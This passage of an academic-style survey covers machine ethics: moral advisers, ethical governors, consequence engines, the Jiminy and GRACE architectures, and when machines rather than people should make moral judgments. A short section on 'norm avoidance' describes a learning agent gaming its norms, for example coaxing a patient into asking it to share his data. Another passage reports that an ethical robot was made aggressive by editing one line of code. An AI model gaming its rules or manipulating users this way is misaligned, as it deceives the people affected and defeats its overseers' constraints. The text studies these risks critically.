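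An adviser can't gather every fact, so Giubilini and Savulescu let the user's values determine which ones matter. For a user who cares about animals, the adviser finds out how a restaurant's suppliers raise their livestock, and for one committed to social justice, it might check what the restaurant pays its staff. They call the result quasi-relativistic, since two neighbours may get different recommendations without either recommendation being a mistake. They write that whenever the adviser's output is "you ought to do x", it could be restated as "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x".

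The adviser's recommendation is conditional on a principle. It can be wrong if the adviser has its facts wrong or misapplies the principle, but a bad principle alone does not make it wrong. It becomes a verdict only when the user accepts the principle, and that verdict is his. He can also drop the principle because he dislikes what it implies, and Giubilini and Savulescu count on this happening. A user who wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way might learn that he should give most of his income to charity. He might then decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and look for another moral outlook. Advice that seems wrong to the user can therefore still help him towards reflective equilibrium.

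Conditional advice leaves the moral judgment to users only if they keep the condition in mind, and in ordinary use of chatbots the condition may never appear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes conversations in which the model told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, careers and substance use, without directing them back to their own values. Some of these conversations ran to more than 200 exchanges. Users kept asking for permission, and many adopted the model's prescriptions as their own standards without working through the moral question themselves.

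The advice from Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser isn't entirely conditional on the user's principles either. They want moral experts to install basic filters so that the adviser would not recommend killing or stealing, whatever those principles are. They defend the filters without appealing to objective moral truth, on the ground that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life on people who reject them. They admit that the adviser would be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. Experts could also prepare whole versions of the adviser, for example for a Catholic who wants to live by the Church's teaching but is unsure what it requires. She would supply only the aim of being a good Catholic, and the experts' interpretation would determine most of the moral content of the advice.

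Finding out a user's principles is a separate problem. O'Neill and colleagues list surveying users, watching their choices, and inferring their values from the choices of people who seem similar. An adviser that used the last method could give a user advice based partly on other people's values. In 2022, O'Neill and colleagues knew of investment services that would avoid weapons or tobacco at a client's request, but of no system that let people tailor its recommendations to their moral values in detail.

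### Predicting what a surgeon would say

An adviser can also present its answer as a prediction about the user. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, tell of a transplant surgeon who learned at 3 a.m. that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, could not review their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to predict what such a surgeon would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial, in five steps:

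1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Tidy the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the list with new participants.
3. Show people pairs of patients in which the relevant features conflict, and record whom they choose. They may also choose to flip a coin.
4. Train a model to predict each person's choices, and test it on choices it has not seen.
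5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's early surveys, the vast majority of participants agreed that race, religion and wealth should not count in choosing between patients, and almost everyone thought that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should. Participants were more divided over criminal records and dependent children. Because the model uses features that people themselves named, it can show which of them led to a prediction. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that the features have fixed weights. For example, having several children may count in favour of a patient, but not if he has a conviction for child abuse.

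In Step 5, which is ambitious, researchers would measure the effect of ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing how their choices change. They would detect confusion by checking whether a feature matters to someone when there are nine features to consider but not when there are three. They would reduce bias by hiding characteristics such as race. Because a postcode can reveal race, they would then check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these techniques, and they concede that confusion may be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context.

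The surgeon first decides which patient he favours, say patient A, and then runs a model trained on his own choices in hundreds of earlier conflicts. If the model also selects A, he can be more confident. If it selects someone else, he has a reason to stop and think, and to consult the ethics committee if there is time. The decision remains his. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the model's output as evidence, and say they do not aim to build a machine that tells people what is really moral.

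As with ATTENDING, the surgeon makes a plan before the machine responds, so a recommendation prompts him to reappraise it. Agreement is weaker evidence for the plan than it may seem, because a model trained on the surgeon's choices reproduces every error that step 5 fails to remove. Nobody can check the corrected prediction directly, because the rested, fully informed and impartial surgeon whose choice it predicts does not exist. Step 5 also depends on a moral judgment about what counts as bias. If the surgeon and the surveyed public share a prejudice that nobody recognises as one, the model will treat it as part of his values.

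### Values that need correcting

Klincewicz thinks this dependence on the user's values is the central flaw in Savulescu and Maslen's proposal. He imagines John, a white American raised among racists, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. The question is whether their system would have changed what John did.

Klincewicz considers how John might respond to each subsystem. The monitor may inform John that the victim is Chinese, which he will take as a reason to keep quiet. The prompter may alert him that the officer is breaking the law. In Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, a mob carried out a lynching even after police officers told them it was a crime. The adviser may find that John has given fairness and benevolence the maximum weight, and recommend that he report the officer. John will reply that he cares a great deal about fairness but that Chinese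 people don't count in such situations. If the system lowers his weights because he did nothing, he will protest.

Klincewicz objects that advice drawn from a user's values cannot correct those values, but his example illustrates a slightly different problem. The adviser gives John the right advice, based on values he sincerely claims to hold. John ignores it because he does not apply those values to some people. The objection applies more directly to a user who openly gives fairness a weight of 0, because then even the recommendation will be bad. Giubilini and Savulescu's filters would not help much in either case, since looking the other way is neither killing nor stealing.

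A defender could reply that no adviser can move a person who rejects its advice. Klincewicz accepts that John would probably resist any machine, but thinks a different kind would have a better chance of moving him.

### Arguing from moral theory

Klincewicz's alternative is a program that reasons from established moral theories. If John asked whether to report the officer, it would answer yes or no and give reasons. It might start from premises John finds uncontroversial and argue from Kant's ethics, utilitarianism or Rawls's theory of justice, perhaps choosing the theory closest to John's own outlook. Klincewicz thinks racism is at least arguably incompatible with all three theories. John could then no longer explain the problem away without noticing. He would have to act on the argument, knowingly reject it, or hold beliefs he can see are contradictory.

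This design leaves the most moral judgment to the adviser, whose premises do not depend on what the user values. The adviser's designers need to choose among moral theories that give different answers in many cases. The choice hardly matters in John's case, where the theories agree, but it would matter a great deal in the case of the surgeon with one kidney. Choosing the theory the user already favors makes the argument more persuasive but no more likely to be right. *AI Moral Enhancement* objects more generally to treating a machine as an oracle that reliably gives right answers, because this assumes people already know many things they are still working out.

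Klincewicz also expects John to trust a machine more than he would trust a person. He cites evidence that people trust automated systems, sometimes more than they should, and that well-designed technology can change behaviour. None of this evidence concerns a machine arguing with someone about race. Psychologists, including Liu, Moore and colleagues in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, have also questioned whether people would take moral advice from machines.

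An adviser designed to change people's values is open to the charge of paternalism, which means interfering with people against their will for their own good. Klincewicz makes this charge strongly. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin contrasted seat-belt laws, which restrict people trivially, with a ban on mountain climbing, which could take away something central to a person's sense of who he is. Beliefs, including racist ones, can also be central to that sense. Some philosophers hold that people should remain free to be morally bad.

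Klincewicz replies that the machine persuades John without coercing him, so John still decides what to believe. Klincewicz acknowledges that people can misuse reasons, for instance by playing on someone's neuroses, overwhelming them with information, or leaving out relevant facts. Even honest persuasion may fail to respect a person if it expresses contempt or gives them no chance to deliberate. According to Klincewicz, neither problem applies, because the machine has no attitudes towards John and invites him to deliberate more than he otherwise would. John has also chosen to use it.

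The reply works for the arguments, but it fits badly with Klincewicz's hope that the machine will benefit from people's undeserved trust in technology. The machine has persuaded John if he weighs its argument and changes his mind. But if he reports the officer because he assumes that computers are usually right, the argument played no part in his decision, and a machine designed to encourage that assumption has bypassed his judgment.

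In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish deferring to someone from learning through them. A person who takes a friend's word that it is raining is deferring, while one who looks out of the window because the friend pointed is learning through the friend. The paper argues that even when a moral adviser is correct, a user who simply defers to it may do the right thing without understanding why, and may lose the skill of working it out. If John reported the officer only out of deference, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai would expect him to go back to ignoring such abuse once he no longer had the machine.

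## How are machines built that judge right and wrong, and when are they needed?

A moral adviser has no effect if the person it advises ignores it. A machine that acts by itself doesn't have to persuade anyone, but some part of it must judge what it may do. Several designers have given that job to a separate moral module, which sets limits on how the rest of the machine pursues its task.

### A governor for weapons

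The roboticist Ronald Arkin worked on robots that can attack a target without a person starting or confirming the attack. He compares such a robot to a soldier, in that somebody has to give it a mission and it may use lethal force only in support of that mission. A human therefore remains in the loop, but only at the highest level.

Below that level the decisions fall to what Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, call an ethical governor. It is a separate module between the robot's planning software and its weapons. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, set out how it works:

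1. The governor intercepts any command that involves lethal force.
2. It turns the available information about the situation into logical statements.
3. It checks the command against constraints, which express the law of war and the rules of engagement as prohibitions and obligations. If the command breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoes it.
4. If the command passes, the governor looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

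Each constraint has a logical form, a flag that makes it active or inactive, and descriptions in ordinary language for a second component, the responsibility advisor. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan built a prototype of this component that gives advice before the mission begins. Their paper, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), also discusses what follows if operators can override the system. In that case, the governor's veto still binds the planning software but is only a recommendation to the operator.

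The governor also depends entirely on the facts it receives in step 2. Arkin's team assumed that the robot could tell targets from everyone else despite the fog of war, and they supplied the relevant information with each test scenario. Their case studies therefore show how the constraints work on given facts, but not whether a robot could establish those facts in battle.

A later version of the governor monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease often takes away control of the facial muscles, so a caregiver may misread the patient and the relationship can suffer. According to Dennis and Fisher, this governor detects cues such as raised voices and responds with a remark or a gesture. It vetoes nothing and leaves the patient and caregiver to decide what to do next, so a design first used to judge the use of weapons has come close to a reappraising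 adviser.

### Simulating the consequences

Arkin's governor checks an action against rules. Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a consequence engine, which simulates every action open to the robot and compares the results. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the test scenario, in which a robot is heading for a target while a person walks towards a hole. The robot and the person each get a score for every simulated outcome: 0 if safe, 4 after a collision, and 10 after falling into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among its safe actions as usual. Otherwise it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the person.

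Suppose higher scores are worse, and carrying on gives the person a 10 and the robot a 0, while getting in the way gives each a 4. The robot then gets in the way, although it would normally avoid a collision. If the rule gave priority to the robot's own score, the robot would carry on and the person would fall. The designers therefore made the system's most important moral judgment in advance, when they decided to put people before robots.

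Winfield's team tried this with an e-puck, a small, simple robot. Other e-pucks played the people and were programmed to avoid collisions, so the robot could divert them by approaching. With one person in danger, it succeeded every time. With two, it saved both in 9% of runs, only one in about 49%, and neither in about 42%. The result depended on noise, on which of the two moved first, and on whether the robot had time to reach both.

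An advantage of a separate module is that engineers can check it on its own. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine for a model checker, a program that works through every possible run of another program. They simplified the world to a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, where two people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They proved that whenever the robot registered that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person never fell in. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

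The proof takes the scores as given, and they can have unintended results. Dennis and colleagues add up the scores of everyone in the same category so that the robot harms as few people as possible. With the numbers above, colliding with three people scores 12 and letting one person fall scores 10, so the robot would let that person fall.

A separate module is also easy to attack. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a collection by eight researchers, Winfield reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. Simulation can predict a fall, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that it can establish a risk to someone's free will or autonomy, which is the main thing at stake when a patient refuses treatment.

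### Settling conflicts between stakeholders

The consequence engine ranks people above robots and takes no account of what different people think it should do. Jiminy, the adviser that holds a model of each stakeholder's norms, is meant for cases in which those norms conflict. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, explain its method with a smart home whose sensors detect a teenager smoking marijuana where that is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders and the sensors supply five arguments:

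- *A (parents).* This is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and once they know, it should not call the police.
- *B (the law).* This is illegal behaviour, so the house should call the police.
- *C (manufacturer).* The company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it.
- *D (the teenager).* If the marijuana is medical, nobody can infer that smoking it is illegal.
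- *E (the sensors).* The smoking is recreational.

A and C each contradict B. D attacks B less directly, by undercutting its inference from smoking to illegality. E removes the assumption D depends on.

A set of arguments can be accepted together if none of them attacks another and the set counters every attack from outside. Here the sets that can't be enlarged without breaking these conditions are {B, E}, under which the house calls the police, and {A, C, E}, under which it doesn't. If the sensors had shown a medical purpose, D would have been accepted and would have defeated B, so the house wouldn't have called the police.

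To choose between the two sets, Jiminy compares the values behind the arguments. Liao and colleagues assume a ranking with legality at the top, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers, and health. B promotes legality and health, while A and C together promote health and the other four. Their democratic principle in effect compares the highest-ranked value in each set, so {B, E} wins because B promotes legality, and the house calls the police. Their elitist principle in effect compares the lowest-ranked value in each set, which is health in both, so the sets tie.

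So the same facts, norms and ranking give a clear answer under one principle and no answer under the other. Jiminy can explain to the parents that it accepted B, which arguments it rejected, and how the alternative compared, which is far more than most machines can offer. But it cannot explain why legality comes before their autonomy, because Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given.

### GRACE and the flattening problem

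Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE, published in January 2026, to put a moral module around an AI agent of almost any kind. They start from what they call the flattening problem. In the standard description, an agent keeps an internal state b, and a policy π picks its next action, a = π(b). The agent's goals, what it ought not to do, and how to reconcile the two are all compressed into π. If π is a neural network, nobody can see why the agent acted as it did. Its norms may fail in unfamiliar situations, the people it affects have no particular rule to object to, and testers have to examine the whole policy to check its ethics.

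GRACE replaces the single policy with three steps:

permitted types = Moral Module (observation)

proposed action = Decision-Making Module (permitted types, observation)

action = Guard (proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The Moral Module works out which types of action are morally permitted. The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent and proposes the permitted action that best serves the agent's task. The Guard checks the proposal and blocks it if it does not belong to a permitted type. The Guard may then request a different action or suggest one.

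The modules use types of action because moral reasons apply to types of action. An agent dials a number or produces the next words of a reply, but there are no moral reasons for or against dialling as such. There are reasons to protect someone's privacy or to report a danger. Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who observed that one movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. The Guard must therefore determine whether a particular phone call counts as, say, reporting a danger, which is hard, and in an uncertain environment it may only be able to estimate this.

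The Moral Module uses a logic of reasons that the philosopher John Horty developed. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. Each rule links a kind of fact to a type of action, as in "if the patient has expressed a wish, follow it". A rule applies when its fact is present. If two applicable rules conflict, the one with the higher priority defeats the other. If nobody has ranked them, neither defeats the other, and the machine may follow either.

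### The Moral Advisor

The rules and their priorities grow through feedback from the Moral Advisor. Jahn and colleagues define it as a function of the action a and the situation s:

MA(a, s) = nothing, if a was not wrong in s

MA(a, s) = (a, φ, P), if it was

Here φ is the type of action the machine should have taken and P is the reason. A complaint without a reason would not fit the format.

One worked example is a fictional therapy assistant based on a language model, offered as an illustration and not as an endorsement of AI therapy. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's express wishes. A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private and he has expressed no wish, so only the privacy rule applies. The Moral Module instructs the rest of the system to protect his location. The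 assistant cannot usefully alert anyone without revealing where he is, so it does nothing.

In response, the Moral Advisor returns the triple (do nothing, report the risk, the harm was foreseeable). The Moral Module first traces the fault to its own rules, rather than to the Decision-Making Module or the Guard, because it had never listed reporting among the permitted types. It then adds a rule that foreseeable harm is a reason to report, and ranks it above every rule that applied in the criticised case, here the privacy rule.

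| Situation | Rules that apply | Permitted types of action |
|---|---|---|
| The patient announces the plan, before the correction | Privacy | Protect his location |
| The same message, after the correction | Privacy, foreseeable harm (ranked above privacy) | Report the risk |
| He also asks the assistant not to intervene | Privacy, foreseeable harm, his wish (harm and wish both ranked above privacy) | Report the risk, or follow his wish |

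In the last row, nobody has ranked foreseeable harm against the patient's wish, so the Moral Module permits both options and the Decision-Making Module chooses between them. It might base its choice on how likely the patient is to hurt himself, whether intervening would succeed, or what suits its therapeutic goal. If it decides to report, the Guard checks details such as whether the number to be called is really an emergency number.

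GRACE's Moral Advisor judges the machine's conduct, and the machine has to revise its rules accordingly. This reverses the roles in ATTENDING and the surgeon's model, whose responses a person can disregard. Jahn and colleagues allow that the machine might in principle dispute a correction, but the Moral Advisor makes the final decision. It therefore functions as a judge or supervisor, and a body of norms such as a publicly agreed constitution could also fill the role.

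In this arrangement, the correction comes only after the wrong, so the patient in the first message gets no help and only the next one benefits. A lack of correction is also ambiguous. The function returns nothing when the machine has behaved well, but it would also return nothing if the Moral Advisor had missed something, and in practice the Advisor rarely sees the whole situation.

The last row of the table is more troubling for the design as a whole. Whether to override the wish of a patient who intends to hurt himself is clearly a moral question, but GRACE leaves it to the module whose job is to pursue the task. Jahn and colleagues present this as a strength, because a neural network can weigh details that the rules leave out. But the network's reasons for choosing are then as hidden as they were in the single policy π, and this happens precisely when the moral reasons conflict and nobody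 has ranked them. The Moral Advisor could rank the two rules after the first such case, but a ranking that fits one patient's wish may not fit the next.

Jahn and colleagues had two proof-of-concept programs, one for language models and one for agents that learn by trial and error, and were still building the full system. They planned to measure how much the moral limits reduce performance, how reliably the system follows them, and how well it learns from real human overseers.

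### Learning reasons on a bridge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) applies Horty's logic to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Baum and colleagues object to rewarding such an agent for behaving well, because this requires a number for the moral quality of each action and leaves the agent unable to give a reason for what it does.

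In their example, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown if nobody pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them in. The agent has learned two rules: wait if someone is on the bridge, and rescue anyone who is drowning. When a person on the bridge blocks the way to a person in the water, the agent cannot follow both rules.

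If the rules have no order of priority, the agent picks one at random. If it picks waiting, a "shield" removes the step towards the bridge from its options, leaving it free to move in the other directions, pull someone out of an adjacent square, or stand still. A "moral judge" then reports that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning, and the agent ranks rescue above waiting from then on. The agent learns the right priority only from a wrong choice. If it had picked rescue, the judge would have returned nothing and the rules would have stayed unranked, so the agent would have chosen at random again the next time.

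Dargasz (2025) presented the first implementation in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned its reasons from feedback and behaved in line with the obligations it derived from them. Dargasz found the comparison with an agent trained through moral rewards encouraging, but noted limitations in both the architecture and the program. The moral judge in these tests was a set of rules that Dargasz had written, so the experiments show that the agent can recover a consistent set of moral rules from corrections. Human overseers may contradict themselves or each other, and Baum and colleagues left the handling of inconsistent feedback to later work.

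A fixed order of priority also ignores how many people are affected and how likely a rescue is to succeed. Dargasz considers an agent that has learned to rank rescue first and therefore pushes a person off a bridge to reach someone who is drowning, and regards this as arguably sound reasoning. That may be right if the agent can then pull out both people, but the order would be the same if three people were on the bridge, or if the drowning person were almost certainly beyond reach. Dargasz accepts that the framework can be criticised for neglecting consequences and their probabilities. Winfield's engine has the opposite fault, since consequences are the only reasons it takes into account.

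A learning agent may also learn to game its norms instead of following them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which puts a Jiminy-style moral module over a learning agent, calls this risk "norm avoidance". One way to do this is to bring about an exception that stops a norm from applying. In GRACE's therapy example, a patient's wish outranks his privacy. Even with every module working correctly, an assistant that would do its task better by sharing his data might therefore learn to coax him into asking it to share them.

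### Decisions too fast for advice

An adviser needs much less machinery than this because a person supplies the judgment. The usual argument for building machines that judge for themselves is speed. Ben Byford, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, writes that in self-driving cars, drones and stock trading there is often no time for a human to make a considered decision. Expecting a passenger to stay alert and take over may be less safe than never handing over control. In the same collection, Fabio Fossa points out that self-driving cars are meant to free people from driving, which is a task with a moral side. Society could ban such cars or accept ones with no moral sensitivity, but Fossa would rather explore cars that take moral constraints into account.

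Two philosophers, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, disputed the whole case for moral machines in a 2018 critique. They argued that almost any machine can hurt someone, so if the possibility of harm were enough to require moral reasoning, even a toaster would need it. Designers who want to prevent harm should build safe machines, such as lift doors with sensors that keep them from closing on passengers. Where a machine is too complex to predict, designers can restrict the environment it works in. Nobody can foresee the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this causes no moral problem because it only plays Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also described Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a likely heart attack. Corti works where lives are at stake but leaves the decision to a human.

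Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree about the toaster and about Corti but reject the general conclusion. They think a safe machine is not enough in three kinds of case: when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with another value such as autonomy. In the first kind, for example, a robot built only for safety won't pull you out of a river. In Fossa's example of the third kind, a patient of sound judgment decides to stop eating, but a robot caregiver keeps feeding her without ever physically hurting her. Even in these cases, Formosa and Ryan want a machine to judge only where leaving the matter to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate, and their main example is emergency braking. When there is time, they would often prefer machines that take part in human deliberation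 as advisers.

Formosa and Ryan also doubt that designers can always restrict a machine's surroundings. Robbins later proposed "enveloping" AI, as a dishwasher encloses the washing of dishes, so that nothing unexpected gets in. For a self-driving car, this would mean special zones with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that people outside these zones would still be exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car inside a zone could still break down in front of another.

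Nobody can advise a car during the half second before a crash, but that does not mean the car has to judge, because people can decide beforehand what it should do. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the *Responses*, takes this view of crash dilemmas. He would have the law settle what a car must do and have designers build that in, so that the car need only establish the facts. In Moor's terms it would be an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine. To argue from speed that the car must judge, Formosa and Ryan need a further premise, that a car will meet situations too varied for anyone to settle beforehand. This is plausible for traffic, but their own simplest example, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, applies a decision that somebody made before the crash.

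### Where ethicists disagree

Even when a machine has time to reason, there may be no agreed answer for it to reach. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, whose MedEthEx learned its rule from cases on which ethicists agreed, argue that nobody should let a machine act autonomously in a domain where there is no consensus about what it ought to do. This is their reply to critics who reject machine ethics because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. Many ethical decisions are not matters of life and death, and people can keep making the contested ones themselves.

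The Andersons want moral machines more because of staff shortages than because of speed. There are too few people to care for everyone who needs care, and they think it better to have machines do this work ethically than to leave it undone. Their example is a robot that helps an elderly person live at home. Dennis and Fisher report a simulated test of such a robot, which repeatedly chose among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer of a problem.

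Formosa and Ryan argue that humans often have to choose when ethicists disagree, and that a car facing a crash is in the same position. On the strictest reading, the Andersons' rule would keep self-driving cars off the road until ethicists agreed about crashes. Formosa and Ryan expect such cars to save thousands of lives a year, so disagreement about a rare event would block a benefit that hardly anyone disputes. The rule is more reasonable if it applies to individual decisions rather than whole domains, so that a machine may act on the cases where ethicists agree and must pass the others to a person. But a car in a crash has no time to pass the decision on.

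The rule also assumes that when ethicists agree, they are probably right. If ethicists had once agreed that staff should overrule frightened patients, the rule would have allowed a machine to do so. Still, the rule gives designers a test to apply before they build anything, which the argument from speed does not.

### Noticing what matters

A machine with good rules and a sound order of priority can still go wrong because it fails to notice that something matters. This argument from moral sensitivity applies to all the designs above. Arkin's team supplied the facts about the target. Baum and colleagues attach labels such as "someone is drowning" to each situation, and assume that the agent already knows which first steps lead to a rescue. Dennis and Fisher found in 2018 that the case studies for such systems mostly relied on very simple ways of establishing the facts or on an oracle that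 provided them. With MedEthEx, the nurse has to notice what matters.

Language models have partly changed this. A model can recognise in an ordinary message that a patient means to hurt himself, without anyone having labelled it. But in a system like GRACE, a neural network does this before the explicit reasoning begins. If the network misses a veiled threat, the system won't apply the rule about foreseeable harm, and the Moral Module's account of its reasons will not show the mistake.

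The natural response is to limit such machines to domains where designers can list the relevant facts in advance. Adam Poulsen, also in the *Responses*, would let machines make moral decisions only in predetermined situations. He describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, to respect their independence, but takes back control if they are about to hit something. Formosa and Ryan likewise think that domain-specific moral machines can be built now, but that general ones are still a long way off.

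Rosas argues that when a machine's domain is narrow enough, its designers can work out the right action for each set of facts themselves, so the machine needs no moral reasoning. On his view, it needs such reasoning only when the domain is too broad for that, which is also when it is most likely to overlook something.

In an elderly person's home, the relevant facts may be few enough to list, but their combinations are too many to settle one by one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a care robot should fetch someone another glass of wine. The Andersons treat a request for a fourth glass as a conflict between respecting the person's autonomy and preventing harm, which is the kind of conflict a learned principle can resolve. If a doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, because it may signal depression or interfere with medication, the Andersons' robot contacts the doctor and does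 not bring the wine.

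## What must an adviser justify, and what must an agent justify?

A resident whose care robot withholds her fourth glass of wine and contacts her doctor can fairly ask why that was the right thing to do. Suppose instead that a human carer is about to pour the wine and a program suggests that he think again. The resident's question now goes to the carer. About the program there is only the smaller question of why this decision deserved a second look. (A machine "justifies" something, here, if its output or the people who build and run it can supply the reasons.)

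Recent writing on moral advisers comes close to drawing this contrast. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the view that such systems should be "facilitators of moral reflection" and not "authoritative moral arbiters". *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a shift in research from machines that decide to machines that support human deliberation. Its criteria require an adviser to respond to moral reasons, follow a transparent procedure and adapt to context. A machine that decides for itself should meet those criteria too, so they do not distinguish the two roles. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg come closest with their example of a surgeon who has reason to stop and reflect when the model trained on his own choices disagrees with him, but who still makes the decision.

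These descriptions suggest a standard of justification for each role. An adviser that suggests reappraisal must show that there is a reason for it, such as an inconsistency, a missed consideration or a distorting influence. A moral agent must show that its verdict is right, or well enough supported to act on, and must answer to the people its action affects.

### False beliefs and badly formed ones

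Epistemologists distinguish evidence that a belief is false, which John Pollock called a rebutting defeater, from evidence that the believer formed it badly, which he called an undercutting defeater. Suppose a wall looks red. A reliable witness's report that it is white rebuts the belief that it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the wall only undercuts the belief, because the wall would look red under that lamp whatever its colour.

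A moral agent needs evidence that the nurse's decision is wrong (rebutting evidence) to overrule him, but an adviser can ask him to reconsider with only evidence that his reasoning is flawed (undercutting evidence). Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a medical case that illustrates the difference, although they use it for another purpose. Cancer patients who join early-phase trials often expect far more benefit than the trials are likely to give. This mistake undercuts their consent, but it does not show that joining was the wrong choice, since some of them might want to take part however small the chance of benefit. A doctor who discovers the misunderstanding therefore has good reason to discuss the decision with the patient again, but the misunderstanding alone is no reason to keep the patient out of the trial.

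Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's discussion of the death penalty shows how easily a criticism of the way people formed an opinion can turn into a claim about what they would think if better informed. The US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued in the 1970s that most Americans lacked the information they needed to judge capital punishment, and that with it they would find the practice unjust. The second claim needs its own evidence, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think a 1976 study supplied. An adviser that only suggests people reconsider their opinion needs to justify only the first claim.

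Distorting influences are the clearest undercutting evidence. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias, and observe that people cite these influences against other people's judgments while exempting their own. An adviser that points to one is therefore holding the nurse to a standard he already applies to others. Rawls went further and would let a person discard any judgment made with hesitation. The difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone with far-right commitments may also feel a faint, uncertain pull towards equality, and Rawls's rule would discard the judgments that might have improved his views. So an adviser has good reason to suggest reconsidering a hesitant judgment, but to leave it standing in the meantime.

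An inconsistency between two judgments shows that at least one is false, but not which. Consistency is a fairly neutral standard between moral theories. *Incoherent by Design* notes that duty-based ethics asks for impartiality, consequentialism for a stable order of preferences, and virtue ethics for integrity of character, and that none of these allows a person's commitments to vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. But it is not neutral to decide which situations are equivalent, as the contrast-case procedure requires.

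A missed consideration is the hardest thing for an adviser to raise without taking a side, because most facts that matter to a verdict favour one verdict over another. If a program reminds the nurse that the patient took a sedative an hour before she refused, it casts doubt on how she reached her decision and gives the nurse a reason to ask her again. The adviser has to be able to show that the fact is true and relevant, but does not have to show that it settles the matter.

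*Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support* (2022) sketches a challenge that mixes the two kinds of evidence. The assistant says that it also thought option A best at first, but then realised that this choice was impulsive or affected by availability bias (the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind), and that it had ignored information which makes A clearly unethical. It proposes option B. The remark about impulsiveness or bias is a reason to reconsider A. What follows argues against A and for B, and needs as much support as a verdict. A designer who only wanted the user to reconsider would leave that part out.

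### When a second look is worth its cost

A reason to look again may still be too weak to act on, since a review takes time and can turn a good judgment into a bad one. A small model shows how strong the reason has to be. Let

- p be the chance that the present judgment is wrong,
- a the chance that a review corrects a wrong judgment,
- b the chance that a review spoils a right one,
- L the loss from a wrong judgment, and
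- c the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, a wrong judgment survives with probability p(1 − a), a new mistake appears with probability (1 − p)b, and somebody pays c. The expected loss becomes L[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b] + c. The adviser should suggest reappraisal when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

L[pa − (1 − p)b] > c.

If p = 0.2, a = 0.5, b = 0.05, L = 100 and c = 2, the gain is 100 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 6, which exceeds c, so the review is worth making. With the other values fixed, it remains worth making as long as p is above (b + c/L)/(a + b) = 0.07/0.55, or about 0.13. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a study.

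Replacing the nurse's judgment with the machine's verdict is an improvement only if the machine errs in fewer than 20% of such cases. To also do better than the review, it must err in fewer than 16%, because the review leaves an expected loss of 16, with 14 from mistakes and 2 from the review itself.

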